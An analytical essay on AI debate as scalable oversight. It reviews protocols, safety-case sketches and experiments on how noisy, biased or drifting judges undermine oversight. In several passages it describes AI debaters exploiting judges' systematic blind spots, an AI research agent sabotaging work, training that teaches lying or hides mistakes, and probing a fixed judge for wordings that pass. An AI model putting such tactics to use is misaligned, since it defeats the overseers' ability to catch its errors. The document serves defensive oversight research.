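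An average error rate is not enough for a proof when an adversary controls what the judge sees. The proof in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) needs a stronger condition. The paper models a person who reviews one AI system's claim through a series of small checks. For example, an organiser might test a conference schedule by picking one of its requirements at random and checking it against the records. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it if any check fails.

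Their guarantee requires limits, in every round, on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. It doesn't require the checks to be independent. Because the AI system's answers can influence which question comes next, the limit on passing false claims must hold after every possible course of the dialogue, not just on average over ordinary dialogues.

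Human error also limits how many checks are useful. Suppose a check done properly passes a false claim at most half the time, and the person makes a mistake 5% of the time. A false claim then passes each check at most 55% of the time and passes all six of six checks less than 3% of the time. But a true claim may pass all six only 74% of the time, and more checks would lower that. Zhang and colleagues leave the human error rates to be supplied for each application, and their own simulations use AI systems in place of people.

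### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposes a way for the opponent to correct shared errors. In his account, debate speeds up a long computation that queries H, a stochastic oracle standing for human judgment. The usual theory assumes that the full computation would give a safe result with the real H, errors included. Irving considers this a strong assumption, because the computation would have to avoid every question on which people are systematically wrong.

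He replaces it with an assumption that H makes few enough errors, in places nobody knows. If μ is a probability distribution over questions and ε is a number between 0 and 1, the assumption is:

H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of the questions drawn from μ.

Irving hopes that other methods can deal with the errors whose location people do know.

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Irving adds a step in which Bob chooses a classifier R, a rule that marks each question either 1 or 0, subject to two conditions:

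- **Rewrite.** Whenever the debate consults H on a question that R marks 1, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.
- **Infrequent.** R may mark at most an ε-fraction of the questions drawn from μ.

If Alice's case relies on human errors, an honest Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. His limit lets him correct every error, because H errs on at most an ε-fraction of questions. An honest Alice needs an argument that still works after Bob has changed the answers he marked. If H's own errors are on other questions, up to a 2ε-fraction of the answers could be wrong. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives an ε-fraction of errors.

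For example, suppose μ gives equal weight to 10,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite the answers to 100 of them. If Alice's claim needs the support of a majority of 1,000 papers and 667 support it, Bob can overturn 100 and she still has 567. If it needs a majority of 99 papers and 66 support it, he can take away her majority by overturning only 17. A two-thirds majority may be too weak if the argument draws on few questions.

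R is far too large to write out, since it covers every possible question. Irving suggests using a copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier. The protocol saves this copy after Bob has seen the question under debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, and he answers from the same saved state each time, so his answers can't adapt to the argument. To check that Cliff doesn't reject too often, the protocol samples questions from μ and asks him about each, which requires no human answers.

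Cliff must have worked out in advance which questions to reject, and this could be very hard. Irving would like to build him gradually during the debate but hasn't found a way, because questions in different branches of the argument may overlap. Irving is also unsure what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

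### Which questions count?

Whether ε is small depends on which questions μ contains. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. A judge could be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions but on most of the questions in a debate, if the debaters steer towards subjects she misunderstands.

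Both choices of μ cause problems. With the natural distribution, the assumption about H is more believable, but Bob may be allowed to overwrite every answer to the unusual questions the debate reaches, in which case an honest Alice can't win. With the induced distribution, Bob can overwrite the answers to only a small share of the questions asked, but the judge may be wrong about many more of them. Experimenters can observe the induced distribution in the trained debaters' behaviour, though further training would change it. Irving says the limit on errors remains an assumption in either case.

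Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, gives an analogy in which the natural distribution works badly. An oracle replaces the human and always answers correctly whether a given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, and μ spreads evenly over all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs have any bearing on the one under debate, so Bob can overwrite all the relevant answers. Alice then has little hope of winning unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

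Wei Dai notes that this relies on Bob choosing his classifier after he sees the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. If he had to choose it first, he couldn't tailor it to one debate. An all-knowing honest Bob would lose nothing by choosing first, because he could mark all of H's errors in advance, but a real Bob would have to guess which errors would matter.

### How large is ε?

Wei Dai also objects that nobody can measure ε by experiment. Many of the questions debate is meant to answer have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

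Irving replies that in some cases, better-resourced judgments, such as those of expert teams with more time, can stand in for the truth. Comparing ordinary judges with them would give some idea of ε if the experimenters also knew μ, which he says is hard. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on the task and then lower it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing" but expects that developers will have to set several safety parameters in the same way.

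Comparing ordinary judges with expert teams reveals the errors that time and expertise remove, but not those that both groups share. Raising ε until progress stops measures how much error the task can tolerate, but people's error may exceed that limit. If it does, the protocol would run smoothly and still give wrong answers.

Retests offer a partial check that needs no answer key. When a judge gives two different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so her error rate is at least half her rate of disagreement with herself. If annotators changed 25.8% of their answers to questions that had a right answer, at least 12.9% of all their answers would be wrong. Some of the texts they labelled may have had no right answer, though. A retest can show that ε is too low but not that it is high enough, because a judge who makes the same mistakes both times never disagrees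 with herself.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the post, asks for a richer theory of human error. He points out that people err more when they are sick, tired, rushed or manipulated, and that some of these causes produce mostly random errors while manipulation produces directed, predictable ones. Irving's assumption counts both kinds of error alike and lets them fall in the worst possible places. This is safe, but it uses up Bob's allowance on random errors that a majority vote could have removed.

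### What a safety case asks of the judges

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and the developer must show that it won't sabotage the work. Debate trains the agent to be honest, and training continues while it is in use. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgments and covers a field where its authors expect less human bias.

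The judge in this sketch is an AI system that imitates human judges. Buhl and colleagues say that random errors "should wash out" during training, so they ask for limits only on systematic error, both in how human judgments differ from reality and in how the simulated judge differs from the humans it imitates.

Random errors do wash out if they hit both sides equally. Suppose an honest debater would win a proportion w of its debates, and each verdict has a chance q of flipping at random. The proportion becomes

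w(1 − q) + (1 − w)q = q + w(1 − 2q)

If every verdict has the same chance q of being flipped, and q is below 50%, the flips multiply the difference between two strategies' win rates by 1 − 2q, which shrinks it but never reverses it. When q is 15%, honesty keeps 70% of its advantage, and training needs roughly twice as many debates to detect it. But if the flips mostly favour lies, they can reverse the advantage, and more training would then teach the agent to lie.

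Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to support the limit on human error. In mathematics and similar fields, researchers could compare verdicts with known answers, though good results there may not carry over to other subjects. Elsewhere, they could look for known biases, but would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues leave open how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish, and suggest that rules letting debaters block claims likely to trigger human bias might help. Whether prover-estimator debate could include such a rule is an open problem in UK AISI's agenda.

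The sketch's final safeguards also depend on how much the judges' errors overlap. The company uses a finished research paper only if it passes n separate debates. A false paper that has a 10% chance of passing each debate would pass three 0.1% of the time if the errors are independent, but it can still pass about 10% of the time if all three judges have the same blind spot.

Buhl and colleagues also assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible. They argue that the agent would need some minimum number of bad actions to sabotage the research, and that its error rate is too low for it to reach that number. Suppose sabotage takes 100 bad actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%, which gives an average of 10 errors per run. If all the errors occur in one run out of a hundred, perhaps because the judges share a blind spot there, that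 run contains 1,000 of them. The sketch allows for this by giving the error rate a range of possible values, so the calculation depends on knowing how uneven the rate is.

In a comment on AISI's work, Irving splits the safety of debate into two conditions. The full computation, with every branch of the argument and every human judgment, must still be safe if its inputs change slightly, and training on debate must produce one of those slightly changed versions. Systematic human bias can make the first condition fail, and then even a perfect debate protocol would only reproduce the wrong answer with less computation.

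### Mistakes that training leaves behind

An error rate that is low before training may not stay low. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training AI systems on human approval concentrates their mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI systems that do safety research, especially on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

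As a simple model, suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes, 90 of one kind and 10 of another. Reviewers catch 95% of the first kind but only 10% of the second. Each round of training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch.

| | Visible mistakes | Hidden mistakes | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 87% |
| After one round | 4.5 | 9 | 38% |
| After two rounds | 0.2 | 8.1 | 12% |

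Training has removed more than 90% of the mistakes, but reviewers now catch only 12% of those that remain, even though their own habits haven't changed. Someone who still relied on the 87% reliability measured before training would be badly overconfident. The model also makes an assumption favorable to training, that the system never learns to turn a visible mistake into a hidden one.

This is the same problem as Irving's two distributions. The judge's error rate on natural questions is a poor guide to her error rate on the questions that remain once training has removed the mistakes she can see. Unlike ordinary review, a debate has an opponent looking for mistakes, who should expose some of the hidden ones. But a mistake the opponent points out still survives if the judge's bias leads her to dismiss the objection.

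Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers share biases, and that the AI systems producing the evidence share training data and methods. They imagine ten papers that all suggest a new AI system is safe but rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong, so someone who treats them as independent will be much too confident that the system is safe.

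The same applies to a claim that rests on 66 supporting papers out of 99 and fails if 17 of the 66 are wrong. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the claim fails less than 0.1% of the time. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the claim fails 10% of the time. A judge who checks a few papers one by one would see no difference between the two cases unless someone raised the shared assumption.

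Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples but don't measure how quickly mistakes become hidden. There is some evidence of shared bias under oversight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol, and warned that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment also tended to reach the wrong verdict when most members started with a false belief.

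An experiment could directly test how training debaters affects judges' error rates. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and treating the experts' answers as correct. Researchers could train debaters against non-expert judges and measure the judges' error rate before and after training. If it rose while the judges' answers to a fixed set of questions stayed the same, the debaters would have learned to find the judges' existing mistakes.

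## Can procedure make judges consistent enough?

Debate organisers can collect more judgments or control how they present each question to the judge. Both take time and money, and each removes only some kinds of inconsistency.

### Asking one person again

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 students and found the same.

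| Study | Time between guesses | Error of first guess | Error of the average of two | Estimated error after unlimited guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | none | 555 | 508 | 420 |
| Vul and Pashler | three weeks | 542 | 447 | 318 |
| Steegen and colleagues | none | 589 | 541 | 480 |
| Steegen and colleagues | three weeks | 517 | 467 | 381 |

These are mean squared errors. An error of 589 means missing by about 24 percentage points, and 541 means missing by about 23, so the second guess reduced the error by about one point.

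The last column is an estimate from the published figures. In the third row, the first and second guesses had errors of 589 and 615, or 602 on average, and averaging the guesses lowered this by 61. If the occasion noise in the two guesses is independent, averaging removes half of it, so the noise accounts for 122 and the remaining error is 480. By this estimate, between 59% and 81% of the first guess's error would remain however many guesses the person averaged. The estimate is rough because the instruction to give a different guess may have exaggerated the noise, and remembering the first guess may have hidden some of it.

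Waiting between guesses may help, but the evidence is mixed. In the original study, the gain over the first guess was about twice as large after a three-week wait (95 versus 47). In the replication, the wait made almost no difference (50 versus 48).

### Asking different people

Debate judges choose between answers more often than they estimate percentages. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) tested a choice of this kind. Participants judged whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". They judged all 80 pairs three times, either in one session or once a week.

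| Source of the decision | Correct, one session | Correct, weekly sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One person's first answer | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Average of one person's three answers | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Average of three people's answers | 88.5% | 88.5% |

In the single session, using three judgments instead of one raised accuracy by 2.2 points when they came from the same person and by 6.7 points when they came from different people. If each judgment independently had an 81.8% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of three would be right 91.3% of the time. Even with different people, accuracy was lower than this, presumably because some pairs misled many of them.

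A protocol that needs several answers to one question should therefore ask several people. The gain still depends on how much their errors overlap. In *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the average guess beat 70% of individual guesses at the number of sweets in a jar and 62% of those at the number of pages in a book. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that purely statistical explanations of crowd accuracy assume that errors fall equally on both sides of the truth, but experiments show systematic errors.

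Letting people discuss a question before answering can also help. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), 5,180 people at a public event estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Carro and colleagues found no such gain when judges discussed a debate they had read, so the benefit may depend on the question. Discussion also produces one judgment per group, when the five members could have given five independent ones.

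### Asking in both orders

When a judge compares two answers, a and b, asking in both orders separates her view of the answers from her preference for a position. Let s(a,b) be her score when she sees a first, with positive numbers favouring whichever answer came first. Then

content part = ½[s(a,b) − s(b,a)]

order part = ½[s(a,b) + s(b,a)]

Suppose she gives +30 when a comes first and +10 when b comes first. The content part is ½(30 − 10) = 10, so she thinks a is slightly better. The order part is ½(30 + 10) = 20 in favour of whichever answer she sees first. Because the order part is larger, she picks the first answer both times, and asking her only once, with b first, would have recorded a win for b.

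Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, found this pattern in an AI evaluator, a small network that used a language model's internal activity to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The evaluator was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% of the time when it came second. For 75.8% of pairs, it picked whichever reply came first in both orders. The order part of its scores was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, which on its own picked the preferred reply 64.7% of the time.

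An earlier check could not detect this constant push towards the first reply because it relied on a correlation, which doesn't change when the same number is added to every score. Kirin had swapped the order of the replies in 100 pairs, seen the scores move in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.94), and concluded that the evaluator was working.

Kirin's results also show that putting the answers in random order works less well than asking in both orders. With random order, the evaluator would be right about 57% of the time (the average of 94.9% and 19.2%), almost 8 points worse than using the content part.

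A panel can cover both orders without extra judgments by showing each order to half the raters. A single judge has to answer twice and will probably remember her first answer. Debates in which the sides take turns take more work to balance, because each debater responds to what came before, so swapping who speaks first means running a new debate.

### Asking in several wordings

Averaging over wordings works the same way, but the result depends on which wordings the organisers include. In the earlier example of a borderline study, 45% of raters counted against it when asked about flaws, and 65% when asked whether it met the standard. The average of the two is 55%, so the study is left out. With three wordings about flaws and one about the standard, the average falls to 50%.

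Giving the two questions equal weight counts half of the 20% who were unsure against the study. Whether half is the right share depends on how cautious the user wants to be, and asking the question in more ways can't settle that.

Rewording a judge's instructions can help identify verdicts that depend on phrasing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two AI judges the same 10 comparisons under two sets of instructions that meant the same thing, with 20 answers to each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases (10 comparisons for each judge). Accepting only verdicts that stayed the same would have left those five cases undecided. Some of the five may have changed by chance, since 20 answers don't give a stable majority when a judge is almost evenly split.

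### Criteria, separate parts and shorter sessions

Written criteria probably help, but they may not cover new cases. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reuses labels from a study in which two trained research assistants decided whether tweets were about content moderation, the policing of posts on social media. The assistants agreed on 93.9% of tweets from 2020 and 2021 but only 85.6% of tweets from January 2023, so their rate of disagreement more than doubled even though the question was the same. Debaters could learn to raise cases that the criteria don't settle.

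Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend splitting a complex judgment into parts and scoring each one independently before forming an overall view. Suppose a judge scores a study on five aspects, and occasion noise adds a standard deviation of 10 points to each score. If the errors are independent, the noise in the average is about 4.5 points. If a good first impression affects the later scores, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the noise is about 7.7 points. Having a different person score each aspect would prevent this, but it requires five people.

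Political scientists already score texts part by part. Denney and DiGiuseppe had AI models place each sentence of 18 British party manifestos on a left-to-right scale, then averaged the results. For JEV, a commercial AI classifier, the averages had a correlation of 0.97 with experts' placements on economic policy. For 35 speeches to the European Parliament, which were about a dozen sentences long on average, the correlation was 0.81. Having more sentences to average may explain some of this gap, though the topics, languages and human benchmarks also differed. These correlations measure accuracy, and the researchers didn't test whether the same scorers became more consistent by working sentence by sentence. Debate also breaks claims into parts, but a judge who rules on only one part gets no benefit from averaging.

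Carragher and Hancock's experiments provide some evidence on session length. Participants who judged the faces three times in one session, averaging 23 minutes, became more inclined to answer "same", and their accuracy on photographs of different people fell from 78.7% to 69.5%. With weekly sessions, it fell only from 77.3% to 74.6%. The shorter sessions may explain the difference, but the weekly participants had a week to forget the faces between sessions, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately. Weekly sessions were also harder to sustain. Of the 118 people whose first session counted, 83 completed all three.

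Averaging didn't undo the drift. In the single session, the average of a person's three answers was right on 75.8% of the photographs of different people, which is worse than the first answers alone. The average was more accurate overall only because it gained more on photographs of the same person than it lost on photographs of different people.

### Slipping in repeated cases

Organisers can check for such problems by mixing old cases into new work without telling the judges. Testing judges only on questions with known answers is less informative. The accuracy of Carragher and Hancock's participants barely changed across the three rounds of the single session (81.8%, 81.0% and 80.8%), but they changed their decision at least once on 20.8% of the pairs showing the same person and 36.1% of those showing different people. They were right in all three rounds on only 65.5% of pairs.

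The audit should record the direction of each changed answer, to separate noise from drift. Suppose judges see 200 old cases again and change 50 answers, 35 from yes to no and 15 from no to yes. They have become stricter, with the share of yes answers down 10 percentage points, and noise alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

Spending a tenth of the judges' time on repeated cases is enough for the audit to catch shifts that could overturn a clear majority. Checking that judges stay within the stochastic protocol's tolerance takes far more repeats. If a quarter of answers change between occasions, detecting a drift of 1/600 would take about 360,000 repeated cases.

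An audit makes judges more consistent only if the organisers act on it, for example by giving judges a rest or retraining the debaters on recent verdicts. Dropping the judges who change their answers most is riskier, because they may differ from the others in strictness, as the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms did. It is also hard to repeat a long debate without judges recognising it, so audits suit short final questions better than whole transcripts.

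### Replacing the judge with a model

A model trained to imitate human judges doesn't tire and can answer as many questions as the protocol requires. Its answers can also be very repeatable. When Denney and DiGiuseppe resent the same 493 comparisons to JEV, it chose the same winner in 98.6% of them.

However, JEV's verdicts still depended on the order of the answers. In one set of comparisons, it judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates, and in another, which showed more uncertainty about the American debt ceiling. Swapping the two answers changed 8.8% of the interest-rate verdicts and 8.5% of the debt-ceiling verdicts. JEV tended to favour the answer in second place on interest rates but had almost no average preference for either position on the debt ceiling, so a fixed correction for position wouldn't have worked for both.

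The changes were concentrated where JEV was least confident. JEV could also call a comparison a tie, so its chosen option sometimes had a probability below one half.

| Probability JEV gave its choice | Comparisons about interest rates | Verdicts that changed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
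| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

Asking again in the other order only when the probability was below 0.70 would have caught 98% of the changes by repeating 31% of comparisons. This would work less well in a debate if the debaters steered towards questions that the judge is uncertain about.

Not every model is as repeatable as JEV. Yagubyan asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output each time, reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the normal temperature, it took 11 verdicts on average for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. For the less stable half of the questions, 50 verdicts weren't enough.

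GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict also favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan attributes to A's position. But A always came from GPT-4o-mini and B from GPT-4o, so the smaller model may have been favouring its own style.

Storing a model's first answer to each question and reusing it would make the model a deterministic fixed oracle, so the proofs would apply. But the stored answers would still depend on how each question was presented. A debater with access to the model could try thousands of versions of a question, knowing that any version that worked once would work again. With human judges, occasion noise makes it harder to learn which versions work.

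Repeatability doesn't make a model right either. JEV labelled 2,403 tweets four times, and its runs agreed 98.7% of the time. A single run matched the research assistants' labels on 89.0% of the tweets. Requiring all four runs to agree gave 88.2%, so repeating the labelling did not improve the match.

### What a model learns from inconsistent labels

A judge model learns from human labels, so what it learns depends on the kinds of errors in those labels. In the earlier example of tired raters, 60% of attentive raters would call a study flawed. A model trained on the panel whose tired members guess at random would learn a rate of 57% and still favor the right answer. Because the model averages over many labels, it can be more consistent than the people who supplied them.

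A model trained on labels from the panel that defaults to "not flawed" would learn a 42% chance that such studies are flawed, and would lean towards calling them sound no matter how many labels it had.

If annotators favour the first reply and the model sees the replies in the same order as they did, it can learn to favour the first one too. Shuffling the order in the training data turns the annotators' bias into random noise in the labels, but the model can also develop an order bias of its own. Kirin's evaluator trained on randomly ordered pairs and still developed its strong preference for the first reply, which peaked after the second of five passes through the data and disappeared by the fourth. Stopping training at the wrong point would therefore produce a biased judge even from shuffled data.

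*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) shows that an unrepresentative group of raters affects the model trained on their preferences. The researchers trained language models on preferences from the PRISM dataset, using either all the raters or a panel of 145 whose make-up matched the American population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They then compared the models' answers against 75 principles that a separate representative panel of Americans had chosen. The models trained on the matched panel ranked higher under all six ranking methods, despite learning from less data, and the gap was wider for larger models. The raters differed in their lasting views, so the study is evidence about the choice of judges, not the consistency of each one. A shift caused by wording or fatigue would also tilt the labels in one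 direction, and training would not separate it from a difference in lasting views.

### Paying for better judgments on a sample

Organisers can estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong by paying for much better judgments on a small random sample. Suppose ordinary judges have given 10,000 verdicts, and a team of experts re-examines 400 of them, spending 20 times as long on each. This takes as much time as 8,000 ordinary verdicts. If the experts overturn 40 of the 400, the estimated error rate is 10%, plus or minus about 3 points. The sample has to come from the questions that the current debaters raise, and those questions change as the debaters are trained further.

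Even with good reference answers, the sample can leave out the hardest questions. Denney and DiGiuseppe used labels only for tweets on which both research assistants agreed, which excluded 6% of the 2020–21 tweets and 14% of the 2023 ones. An error rate measured on the remaining tweets probably understates the rate on all of them.

The method fails when no better judgment exists. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether an AI system given profiles of named experts produced answers that reflected them. On factual questions with written answer keys, four AI graders gave nearly the same scores. The same graders also judged which answer in each of 112 pairs sounded more like the expert, a question with no answer key. Two preferred answers based on a general stereotype of the person, and two found no difference. Kassis concludes that a panel can reveal this instability but can't establish what the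 experts would do.

The same applies to debates about which research direction is most promising or whether a risk is acceptable. If such questions have right answers, disagreement between two expert teams would give a minimum for their error rate, as a judge's disagreement with herself does, but we would have no way to find a maximum.
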